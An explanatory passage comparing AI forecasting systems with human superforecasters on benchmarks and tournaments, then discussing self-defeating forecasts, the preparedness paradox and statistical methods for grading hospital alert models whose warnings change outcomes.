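In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a small or noisy sample can also produce p-values this high when a real difference exists. The institute acknowledged that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and said its results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

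Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial stake in the answer, objected to the human baseline in the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, the company points out that developers have kept improving their systems while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas Good Judgment normally has them discuss questions and revise their answers. The company cites randomized research from its own earlier project in which teams consistently beat individuals.

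The institute had already listed the old baseline among its caveats. It relies on a statistical extrapolation that it says becomes less reliable over time, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Dominus checked one possible source of bias, the mix of easy and hard market questions, and found that correcting for it would change the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006. This check does not show whether markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If prices have become more accurate since then, an AI system that beats the market by the same margin as the superforecasters did has done something more difficult.

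FutureEval addresses more of the objection than any adjustment can. It uses current professionals, who see the same questions at the same time as the bots and are allowed to talk to each other. Their lead has also almost disappeared. In July, before Metaculus published the spring result, Good Judgment wrote that the Metaculus professionals were still winning "by a large margin". However, FutureEval doesn't test superforecasters working in Good Judgment's own way. Good Judgment says that AI systems have not equalled them in its work for clients, but it calls the sample small.

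### The questions that have resolved so far

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raised a different objection in April. Few of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, and those few leaned towards short horizons and dataset questions. Dataset questions favour AI systems, which can look up a long series and work out how often it moves by a given amount much faster than a person can. Early rankings were also unstable. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, but three had dropped below them by mid-April.

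Later results weakened this objection but did not remove it. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, and Cassi's system had passed them on market questions as well. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because they often concern new, one-off events. Good Judgment replied that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are little different from dataset questions.

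Many market questions are also nearly settled when entrants receive them. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A forecaster who agrees with a price of 97% will usually score well but has little chance to show more skill than the market.

ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of several years, which will be scored as they resolve. FutureEval's questions are chosen to resolve within a season, so it will not score forecasts that far ahead. Neither test yet provides much evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasts for the 2030s.

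### Copying the market price

A forecaster who is shown a market price can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment quotes the institute's own finding that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Its score on those questions is therefore mostly evidence about the traders who set the prices.

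Dominus therefore tested whether entrants improved on the market. Among 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better, after correcting for the number of tests because some entries would appear to beat the market by chance. The comparison is slightly harsh on entrants because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while they were shown the price from ten days earlier. The older price had a Brier score 0.0076 worse, so an entrant who copied it would also have fallen slightly short.

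Two entries came close to passing. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters had −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Judged alone, each beats the market. Dominus argues that judging them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reasoning applies to the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before any scores existed, but it applies less well to Cassi's system, which the institute singled out after it had ranked above the superforecasters on many of the same questions.

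Ordinary models forecast much better when they are shown the market price. The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same market questions, once with the price and once without. They scored 51.5 on the 100-point scale without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who simply submitted the price shown would have scored 70.93, so on average these models made their forecasts less accurate by adjusting the price.

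There are good reasons to doubt that copying market prices explains the parity result. The superforecasters had the prices too, and at least some used them, since one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Copying also earns no credit under the adjusted score, so it cannot alone have put Cassi's system above the market. A close match between forecasts and prices does not prove copying either, because two good forecasters with the same evidence should often agree. Dominus makes no claim about how the outside entrants reached their forecasts, because the entrants do not publish their prompts.

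Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its written reasoning, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But the test covers little more than a dozen decisions, because it started with November 2024 and the Federal Reserve schedules only eight a year. It was also a backtest, though the newspaper took steps to prevent leakage.

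Copying the market price matters much more to a hospital or ministry whose question nobody trades on than to someone who only wants an accurate probability for a question that has a market. The institute's baseline models dropped from 68.1 to 51.5 without the price, which suggests that users without a market may get worse forecasts. However, these models are simpler than the leading systems, and no outside entrant has gone through the same paired test.

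### How many questions are enough?

Suppose that two forecasters answer the same questions and that one is truly better by 0.01 in average Brier score. On a single question the difference between their scores can be far larger and can go either way. Let its standard deviation be 0.15. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing one when none exists, needs

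n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.01² ≈ 1,760 questions.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The required number of questions grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. With the same noise and 99 questions, the number in the spring FutureEval comparison, a tester could reliably detect only differences of about 0.042 or larger.

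The noise is smaller when two forecasters usually agree. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters against the market implies a standard deviation of about 0.065, so detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 330 questions, and the superforecasters answered only 57. Cassi's lead over them on market questions is only 0.0047. Confirming it would take more than four times the 330 questions, even if both had answered the same ones.

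These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. A forecaster who misjudges a war tends to get most of ten questions about it wrong, so those ten provide less evidence than ten on unrelated subjects. If questions come in groups of m and the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which raises 1,760 questions to about 4,900.

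On ForecastBench, an entrant may give up to eight forecasts for one dataset question. The leaderboard counts 521 resolved dataset questions for the superforecasters, but several of these may depend on the same share price or the same run of warm weather. Dominus resampled market questions as if they were independent, so the true intervals for Cassi and the superforecasters are probably wider than the published ones.

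### Winning the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. Forecasts earn more points the closer they are to the answer and the longer they stay there. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. On September 5 an AI system won the Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, other AI systems finished second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, which beat those of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

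A ranking in such a contest is weaker evidence than an average margin over the same opponents, partly because a forecaster can win with correlated bets, as in Paleka and colleagues' example of the presidential election. Suppose ten of fifty questions depend on whether a certain war breaks out, and the chance of war is 50%. A sensible forecaster gives 50% to each of the ten and gets a total Brier penalty of 2.5. A reckless one gives 90% to each and gets a penalty of 0.1 if the war breaks out and 8.1 if it does not. The reckless forecaster's expected penalty is therefore 4.1, which is worse, but half the time the gamble puts that forecaster 2.4 ahead, or 0.048 a question over all fifty questions. That is nearly five times the difference that took 1,760 questions to detect. Among hundreds of entrants, some will have leaned too far in the direction that turned out right, whether or not they meant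 to gamble.

Organizers can reduce the effect. In the bot tournament, Metaculus gives less weight to some questions that are likely to resolve together. When it removed the weights from the spring results, the top ten bots were the same, and only the eighth and tenth changed places. The Cup divides its prize money among human participants in proportion to their points, which gives them less reason to gamble than a single prize for the winner would.

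Luck is a less convincing explanation when success repeats, and AI systems did well in both the spring and summer Cups. In September, Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AI systems. But if the three AI systems in the top five made similar bets, their successes were not independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 past Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters' errors on a question depend on the same outcome. The models were also older and simpler than the systems in the Cup. Still, if several AI systems shared a judgment about the summer's events that proved correct, it would have improved all their scores.

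The Cup's field is also limited, since its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and many answer only some of the questions. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* shows how much skipped questions affect a ranking. One of the platform's own bots placed 33rd in the spring Cup when compared with all 1,130 people who entered, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches but accepts that nobody can easily dismiss AI forecasters any longer.

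## What does it mean when a predicted event is prevented?

A public warning, unlike a tournament forecast, is normally meant to influence the event it predicts. Researchers call any forecast that affects its own outcome "performative". Sociologists and economists had worked out much of the logic of such forecasts by the mid-1950s.

### Prophecies that change their own outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described an imaginary American bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not, and depositors ruin it by withdrawing their money. Merton called a prophecy self-fulfilling if it starts as a false belief and leads people to act in ways that make it true. He was especially concerned that this produces misleading evidence. Whoever started the rumour can cite the bank's collapse as proof that they were right from the start, and Merton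 called the result a "reign of error".

Merton mentioned the opposite case, the self-defeating forecast, only in a footnote, calling it a "suicidal prophecy". In the notation used for the hospital patient, his bank has Y0 = 0 (no collapse if nobody acts on the rumour) and Y1 = 1 (collapse if depositors do). A disaster prevented by a warning has Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0. The records contain only Y1 in both cases, so the false rumour looks accurate and the accurate warning looks false. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this makes it hard to test social theories by their predictions.

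Merton could stipulate that his imaginary bank was solvent, but for a real case he needed evidence. White trade unionists in the United States justified excluding Black workers by calling them strikebreakers. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because many workers the unions kept out of ordinary jobs could find work only where the regular workers were on strike. He pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers. This comparison gives some idea of what would have happened elsewhere without the exclusion, although the industries whose unions changed their rules may also have differed in other ways.

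Merton thought that a prediction could change its own outcome only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) describes his counterexample, a fire-control system, which aims a weapon and "obeys only natural laws". If the system calculates that a shot will miss, it corrects the aim and the predicted miss does not happen. On this view, a forecast can defeat itself without anyone believing it, as long as something acts on it.

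### A correct forecast as a fixed point

A forecaster can try to allow for people's reaction to a forecast, but publishing the adjusted figure causes a different reaction, which calls for another adjustment. Some social scientists concluded that nobody could predict social events both publicly and correctly. Grunberg and Modigliani challenged this conclusion in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper the same year on how polls affect elections.

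As Palacio-Vera explains, Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for an ordinary commodity. Suppliers' decisions depend partly on the price they expect, so a published price forecast P affects the actual price p. We can write this as p = R(P), where R describes the market's whole reaction. A public forecast P* is correct if R(P*) = P*, which makes P* a fixed point of R, meaning a value that the function returns unchanged.

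The same condition applies to probabilities: the published probability must equal the probability of the event after people have reacted to it. Suppose that a flood has an untreated risk of 0.8. People take more precautions the higher the published probability p, and these lower the risk to 0.8(1 − 0.9p). If the forecaster publishes 0, nobody does anything and the risk stays at 0.8. If the forecaster publishes 1, people do everything they can and the risk falls to 0.08. The correct forecast satisfies

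p = 0.8(1 − 0.9p), so 1.72p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.47.

A forecaster who published 0.47 in many such cases would be perfectly calibrated, because floods would follow about 47% of the time. But the risk is 0.8 if nobody acts and 0.08 under full precautions, so a resident who took 0.47 for the risk without precautions would badly underestimate the danger. Publishing 0.8 would protect the town better, because it would provoke more precautions and reduce the chance of a flood to about 0.22, but it would also make the forecaster look badly wrong.

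In this example, the forecaster could find the correct figure by trial and error if people had time to respond to each revision. After publishing 0.8, the forecaster would see the risk fall to 0.22 and publish that instead. People would relax, and the risk would rise to 0.64. The next figures would be 0.34 and 0.56, and later ones would keep getting closer to 0.47, because each error is 0.72 times the size of the previous one. If people reacted more sharply to small changes near the fixed point, the revisions could move away from it, and this procedure would then fail to find the correct forecast even though one still existed.

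The correct forecast also depends on how much people trust the forecaster. With the same river and the same available precautions, if residents responded only half as strongly, the risk would be 0.8(1 − 0.45p) and the correct forecast would be about 0.59. Palacio-Vera objects to Grunberg and Modigliani's result because the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never discover the correct forecast even if it exists. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension of their work in which an imperfect public forecast prevents the price of a farm product from ever settling at its equilibrium.

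### When no correct forecast exists

Now suppose that the town evacuates and closes its flood gates if the published probability is above 50%, and otherwise does nothing. Closing the gates cuts the risk from 80% to 8%. A forecast of 50% or less is too low because the risk stays at 80%, and a forecast above 50% is too high because the risk falls to 8%. No forecast is correct, and the smallest possible error is 30 percentage points, from publishing exactly 50%.

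Boeken and colleagues use a more extreme version of this example, in which policy makers introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above one half. Many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it, so any forecast that gives a single probability is wrong.

The two flood examples differ in how the risk responds to the forecast. In the first, the risk is a continuous function of the forecast, which means that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the risk. For a single probability, continuity guarantees that at least one forecast will be correct if published. The actual risk can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the risk minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less. Because this difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero at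 some forecast, and that forecast is correct. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once, provided that they are bounded and respond continuously to the forecast.

In the second example, the risk jumps from 0.8 to 0.08 and skips the point where it would have equalled the forecast. A jump does not always rule out a correct forecast. If the town closed its gates only for forecasts above 0.9, it would not act on a forecast of 0.8, which would then be correct. If it closed them for any forecast above 0.05, a forecast of 0.08 would be correct. A correct forecast is impossible only when the threshold for action is at least 0.08 and below 0.8, but that range includes many thresholds a town might reasonably choose.

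The assumption of continuity suits Simon's subject, an election, fairly well. Voters come in whole numbers, so the reaction to a poll moves in steps, but in a large electorate each step is tiny and some forecast will be very nearly correct. A single ministry or hospital team that decides whether to act is more like the town with its flood gates. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a general model of markets under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg maintained in 1986 that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction. Both claims can be true, because Grunberg's allows exceptions.

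If the forecaster doesn't know the town's threshold, a correct forecast may be possible again. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Publishing a probability p then triggers the closure with probability p, and the overall risk is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.08p. This is the same formula as in the first example, so the correct forecast is again 0.47. But the town will either close the gates and face a risk of 0.08 or leave them open and face a risk of 0.8, so 0.47 is an average that describes neither situation. A conditional forecast avoids this problem by giving a probability for each action, here 0.8 with the gates open and 0.08 with them closed, though only one of the two can be checked against an outcome.

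Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to evaluate because contradictory forecasts may each come true. If all of a bank's depositors believe the forecaster, a forecast of certain collapse leads them to withdraw their money and the bank collapses, while a forecast of certain survival keeps it open. Either forecast would be correct, so a correct forecast is no evidence that the forecaster knew anything about the bank's finances. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a road they expect to be crowded, "hermits". In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. With a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know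 how far people believe it. This second result relies on people revising their expectations after each error, which they can't do when a warning is about a single disaster.

### What the absence of the event teaches

A town that has closed its gates and stayed dry will want to know whether the danger was real. Suppose that a real threat always strikes unless someone stops it. Let q be the probability that the threat is real, as judged after hearing the warning but before seeing the outcome, and let e be the probability that the action stops a real threat. Two possibilities are compatible with the absence of a disaster. Either the threat was real and the action stopped it, which has probability qe, or there was no threat, which has probability 1 − q. The probability that the threat was real, given that nothing happened, is therefore

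qe / (qe + 1 − q).

The table gives this probability for several values of q and e.

| Probability beforehand that the threat is real (q) | Action always works (e = 1) | e = 0.9 | e = 0.5 | Action never works (e = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 33% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 82% | 0% |

The more reliably a preventive action works, the less evidence there is afterwards that it was needed. If the action never works, the absence of a disaster proves that there was no threat. But if it always works, we learn nothing about the threat, because no disaster would have happened either way.

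People who conclude "nothing happened, so the warning was false" are ignoring the preventive action, as if e were 0. This mistake is usually called the preparedness paradox. Successful preparation keeps the damage small, and the small damage makes the preparation look unnecessary. Critics have called the work to fix computers before the year 2000 unnecessary, for example. The mistake is worst when the action was highly effective. The critics may still be right about a particular case. If q is 10%, the threat was probably imaginary before anyone acted, and it is still probably imaginary afterwards.

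It is also a mistake to conclude that a warning worked just because nothing happened. A disaster would have proved that the threat was real, so the absence of one at best leaves the probability of a real threat unchanged. No figure in the table is higher than its row's starting probability.

A quiet outcome does, however, slightly support the narrower claim that the action prevented a disaster. If q and e are both 0.5, the probability that the threat was real and the action stopped it rises from 25% to 33%, because the quiet outcome rules out the possibility that a real threat got through. The probability that the threat was real falls from 50% to 33%. Neither change justifies much confidence, and there is a two-in-three chance that there was nothing to prevent.

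Two people who agreed about the danger beforehand can draw very different conclusions when nothing happens if they disagree about how well the precautions work. If both started with a 50% chance that the threat was real, the one who thinks the precautions stop nine in ten real threats ends at 47%, and the one who thinks they stop one in ten ends at 9%. A disagreement about whether the warning was true may therefore be about whether the precautions work, which people can often investigate separately.

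### How much evidence the action removes

A real threat does not always lead to harm, and forecasters usually disagree about how large a risk is. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a flood at 0.8 if nobody acts, and another puts it at 0.2. If nobody acts and no flood comes, the first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.2 and the second gave it 0.8, so the evidence favours the second by 4 to 1.

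Now suppose that the town acts, and both forecasters agree that the action stops nine in ten floods. The first forecaster now gives a 0.92 probability of no flood, and the second gives 0.98. If no flood occurs, the result favours the second forecaster by only 1.07 to 1. Ten independent results of no flood would favour the second forecaster by less than 2 to 1 if the town acted each time, compared with about a million to one if it never acted.

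A flood that comes despite the action is much more informative than the absence of one. The first forecaster gave it a probability of 0.08 and the second gave it 0.02, so it favours the first by 4 to 1, the same ratio as for a flood without any action. However, effective protection makes such floods rare. All these ratios depend on the two forecasters agreeing about how well the action works. If the first forecaster can claim afterwards that the action was perfect, a decade without floods is no evidence against the forecast of 0.8.

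### Is an uncheckable warning unfalsifiable?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observation. "The river will flood the town by Friday unless somebody acts" meets this standard because it rules out the town staying dry through Friday if nobody acts. If the town does act, it can no longer make that observation, but the content of the claim stays the same. The same is true of a forecast that gives the flood an 80% chance, except that testing it requires a series of cases in which nobody acts.

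Whether the town flooded can therefore no longer test the warning, but other tests may remain. Suppose the town responded by raising its flood wall by a metre, and a gauge later showed that the water peaked half a metre above the top of the old wall. The town would almost certainly have flooded without the work. If the water peaked well below the old wall, the work made no difference and the warning was wrong about this flood, or at best unlucky. The streets are dry in both cases, so looking at them alone cannot distinguish the two. The gauge can, because raising the wall hardly changes the height of the river. An auditor could in principle make a similar check on Merton's bank by examining its accounts from before the rumour.

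Some preventive actions remove these other signs too. If a government warns of an attack and strengthens its defences, a would-be attacker may give up before making any visible preparations. Observers should then expect to see no preparations whether the warning was right or wrong. The government's claim still has a definite meaning, and evidence from a defector or an opened archive might settle it years later. Until then, people have to judge the claim mainly by the reasons given for it, and the lack of an attack or visible preparations should change their opinion very little.

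A warning becomes unfalsifiable when its supporters will accept no outcome as evidence against it. If the disaster happens, they say the warning was right, and if it doesn't, they say it was prevented, regardless of what anyone did. They can avoid this by stating beforehand how likely the event is without action, how much a particular action should reduce that risk, and what else should be visible if the danger is real. For example, someone might predict an 80% risk that a town will flood unless it builds a higher wall, and expect the water to rise above the old wall. If the town builds the new wall and stays dry, a water level below the top of the old one would still count against the prediction.

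If critics treat a prevented disaster as proof of a false alarm, the forecaster can be vindicated only if the precautions fail. A forecaster who wanted to satisfy these critics would have a reason to warn people too late for them to act.

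## How can a warning system be graded when people act on its warnings?

A hospital's alarm system can issue a hundred alerts in a month, far more than a flood warning system for a river that may threaten a town once in ten years. An evaluator of the hospital system can therefore look for patients whose alerts nobody acted on and use their outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the other patients if staff had not acted. Counting the alerts that came true does not work, however long the record is, because acting on an alert can prevent the event it predicted.

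### One model, two sets of results

Suppose that a hospital first runs a model silently on 1,000 patients, so that staff never see its alerts. The model issues alerts for 100 patients, and 60 of them deteriorate, as do 18 of the other 900. The hospital then shows staff the alerts for the next 1,000 patients, who are just like the first. Staff treat everyone with an alert, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the cases of deterioration, so 15 of these patients deteriorate instead of 60.

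| Measured against recorded outcomes | Alerts hidden | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts followed by an event) | 60% | 15% |
| Sensitivity (share of events that had an alert) | 77% | 45% |
| Negative predictive value (share of patients without alerts who stay well) | 98% | 98% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Brier score of forecasts of 60% and 2% | 0.042 | 0.051 |
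| Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast | 0.072 | 0.032 |

Both columns use the same model, and its forecasts of untreated risk are perfectly calibrated. Yet in the second column it scores worse than a constant forecast, because it forecasts a 60% risk for patients of whom only 15% deteriorate. The negative predictive value does not change, because nobody treated the patients without alerts. If the treatment had prevented every event among the patients with alerts, the AUC would have been 0.45, worse than guessing.

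A model that had really gone wrong could produce the same second column. Suppose that a change in the hospital's data led the model to flag patients with an untreated risk of only 15%, and that the treatment did nothing. Switching the model off would then cause no more patients to deteriorate, whereas in the original example it would cause 45 more in every 1,000 to do so. Many other combinations would also produce an event rate of 15%, such as an untreated risk of 30% with a treatment that prevents half the events, or an untreated risk of 100% with a treatment that prevents 85% of them.

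In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this distortion in two simulations. In the first, they took a published model that uses electronic health records, added simulated treatments for patients it had flagged, and deleted some of those patients' recorded events, as if the treatment had prevented them. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, although its predictions had not changed.

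In the second, they randomly assigned a million simulated patients to 100 simulated clinicians, then repeated this with clinicians who gave increasing weight to the alerts. When the alerts had raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. The hospital example has similar errors, 41% and 75%. But the simulated treatment was extraordinarily strong, reducing the median patient's odds of the event about a thousandfold, so these figures show how large the bias can be rather than its usual size.

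### Adding back the prevented events

If the hospital knows how well the treatment works, it can correct the scores. Ansari and colleagues start from B, the amount by which the model has lowered the event rate among all patients. To find it, they multiply the average reduction in risk among treated patients by the share of patients treated, and subtract the same product for the period before the hospital introduced the model. The corrected scores are then

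positive predictive value = observed value + B / (share of patients with alerts)

sensitivity = 1 − (rate of events without an alert) / (observed event rate + B),

where both event rates are shares of all patients. In the hospital example, treatment lowers the risk of 10% of patients by 45 percentage points, and nobody received it before, so B is 0.045. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.15 + 0.045/0.1 = 60%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.018/(0.033 + 0.045) = 77%. Both match the silent run.

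In the simulations, the corrected scores closely followed the true ones. A real hospital has no true scores to compare them with, and the accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by 30 percentage points instead of 45, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 45% and might conclude that the model had gotten worse. Doctors tend to treat the patients who worry them most, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look useless or harmful. To avoid this, the hospital has to adjust for everything that influenced both who was treated and what happened to them, but no test on the same records can confirm that it has done so.

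Ansari and colleagues show that an error in the estimated effect matters less when alerts add few treatments. If an intensive care unit is always full, a model can change which patients get the beds but not how many do. The error then nearly cancels out if it is the same before and after the model is introduced. But it may differ, because the beds no longer hold the same kind of patients.

The formulas also assume that the model affects care only through its alerts. If nurses check less often on patients without an alert because they are less worried about them, some who would otherwise have stayed well may deteriorate, and the model will seem to have missed them. The method covers only yes-or-no events and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, but many hospital alarms recalculate a patient's risk every hour.

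### Withholding alerts at random

A holdout estimates the untreated risk, meaning the risk if nobody acts on the warning, without requiring evaluators to know how well the treatment works. The computer records an alert for every patient who qualifies but hides a randomly chosen fraction of the alerts from staff. Because the choice is random, the patients whose alerts are hidden resemble the others on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The share of these patients who deteriorate directly estimates the untreated risk. Staff may still notice that some of them are ill and treat them, but the untreated risk includes the effect of that ordinary care.

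The main statistical problem with a small holdout is its imprecision. If the hospital hides ten of its 100 alerts and the untreated risk is 60%, it should expect six events. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/10) ≈ 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 90%. This would usually be enough to show that the untreated risk is well above the 15% in the records, but not to distinguish a model whose alerts still carry a 60% risk from one whose alerts now carry a 40% risk. For a margin of 10 percentage points either way, the hospital would have to hide about 92 alerts.

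Hiding an alert results in an average of 0.45 events that treatment would have prevented. Hiding ten allows four or five more patients to deteriorate, and hiding 92 allows about 41. Ansari and colleagues describe a permanent holdout as a randomized trial that never ends, and warn that it becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on the alerts as part of standard care. A holdout is easiest to defend at the start, when nobody knows whether the alerts help, but those early results become less relevant as patients, equipment and treatments change.

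A hospital could limit the harm from hiding alerts by hiding only those for patients just above the alert threshold, but it would then learn little about the patients in most danger. The results can also mislead if earlier alerts have changed how staff work. Staff may have learned from those alerts to recognize the signs, and so treat patients whose alerts are hidden sooner than they once would have, which makes the untreated risk look too low. If staff have instead come to depend on the alarm, they may overlook these patients, which makes the risk look too high.

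*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of forecasts that influence their outcomes, says that holdouts are difficult to run for models that predict hospital readmission or death. It describes several methods that instead monitor the data people have already acted on. One of these, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, tests whether a change in a stream of data comes from the model's influence or from something else. A hospital that could tell the two apart would know whether to look for a fault in the model, but it would still need to estimate patients' risk without treatment.

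### Do the predictions affect the outcome at all?

Before an organization corrects for the effect of its predictions, it may want to test whether they have any. Comparing outcomes after high and low predictions won't show this, because a competent model gives higher predictions to people who were already at higher risk. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) avoid this problem by assigning predictions at random. Half the cases receive a prediction of "yes" and half "no", whatever their characteristics, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes of the two groups.

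If the event happens in a share a of one group and b of the other, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

With rates of 60% and 15%, as in the hospital example, N is about 9. At that size an average result just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Roughly twice as many cases would detect it four times in five. Smaller effects require far more cases. With rates of 60% and 55%, the formula gives about 750 in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that are too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". A negative result in such a region does not show that predictions are harmless or can safely be ignored in scoring.

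Even with enough cases, the test can miss effects that cancel out. If a warning helps half the people who receive it and harms the other half equally, the overall event rate stays the same. Random predictions also raise an ethical problem, because they would give alerts to some healthy patients and none to some who were very ill. A hospital could instead randomize whether staff see the real alerts, as in a holdout, and compare the two groups of patients.

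Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no data set made for studying such effects, so they adapted one from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random positions on its pages. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the data for men (p = 0.014), but they found no evidence that it did in the data for women (p = 0.87). The effect for men was tiny, and they detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. Position on a page is not really a forecast, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the statistical method than as evidence that forecasts change outcomes.

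### Weighting the patients whom nobody treated

In many hospitals, some patients with alerts go untreated, perhaps because the ward is busy or a doctor disagrees. These patients are usually not typical of all patients with alerts, so scoring the model on them alone can give a misleading result. Suppose that 50 of the 100 patients with alerts look seriously ill and have an 80% risk of deteriorating if untreated, while the other 50 look better and have a 40% risk. Doctors treat 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Of the 50 patients left untreated, 8 from the first group and 16 from the second deteriorate. This is a rate of 48%, whereas the average untreated risk across all 100 patients is 60%.

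Inverse probability weighting corrects this by giving more weight to untreated patients from groups that are usually treated. In the first group, one patient in five was untreated, so each untreated patient counts as five. In the second group, four in five were untreated, so each counts as 1.25. The weighted number of events is 8 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 60 out of 100, which is correct.

The same weights can correct a Brier score. Let Aᵢ be 1 if patient i received treatment and 0 otherwise, pᵢ the forecast of untreated risk, yᵢ the outcome, and gᵢ the probability that a patient with the same recorded characteristics goes untreated. The estimated score for a world in which nobody received treatment is

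(1/n) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)(pᵢ − yᵢ)² / gᵢ.

The weighted formula leaves treated patients out of the sum and gives more weight to similar untreated patients to make up for them. If the model forecast 60% for all 100 patients, the unweighted Brier score for the untreated patients would be 0.264, while the weighted formula gives the correct score of 0.24.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend this method to treatments that can begin at any time. They follow each patient as untreated until treatment starts and then stop the follow-up, a step called artificial censoring. Similar patients who are still untreated receive more weight from that point on. The method depends on three conditions, besides a correct model of who gets treated:

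- Exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded history, those who receive treatment would have had the same risk without it as those who do not.
- Positivity: every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated.
- Consistency: a patient who in fact followed a course of treatment, or went without, has the outcome that the forecast for that course describes.

Exchangeability fails in the example if doctors base treatment on how ill patients look but nobody records it. An analyst would then see 100 similar patients, half of them treated, and give each untreated patient a weight of 2, which would leave the estimate at 48%. Positivity fails if doctors treat all 50 of the patients who look seriously ill, because no untreated patient is left to represent them. If they treat 49, the remaining patient gets a weight of 50, and that one outcome changes the estimated risk for all 100 by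 50 percentage points. Weighting is therefore least reliable when staff act on nearly every alert.

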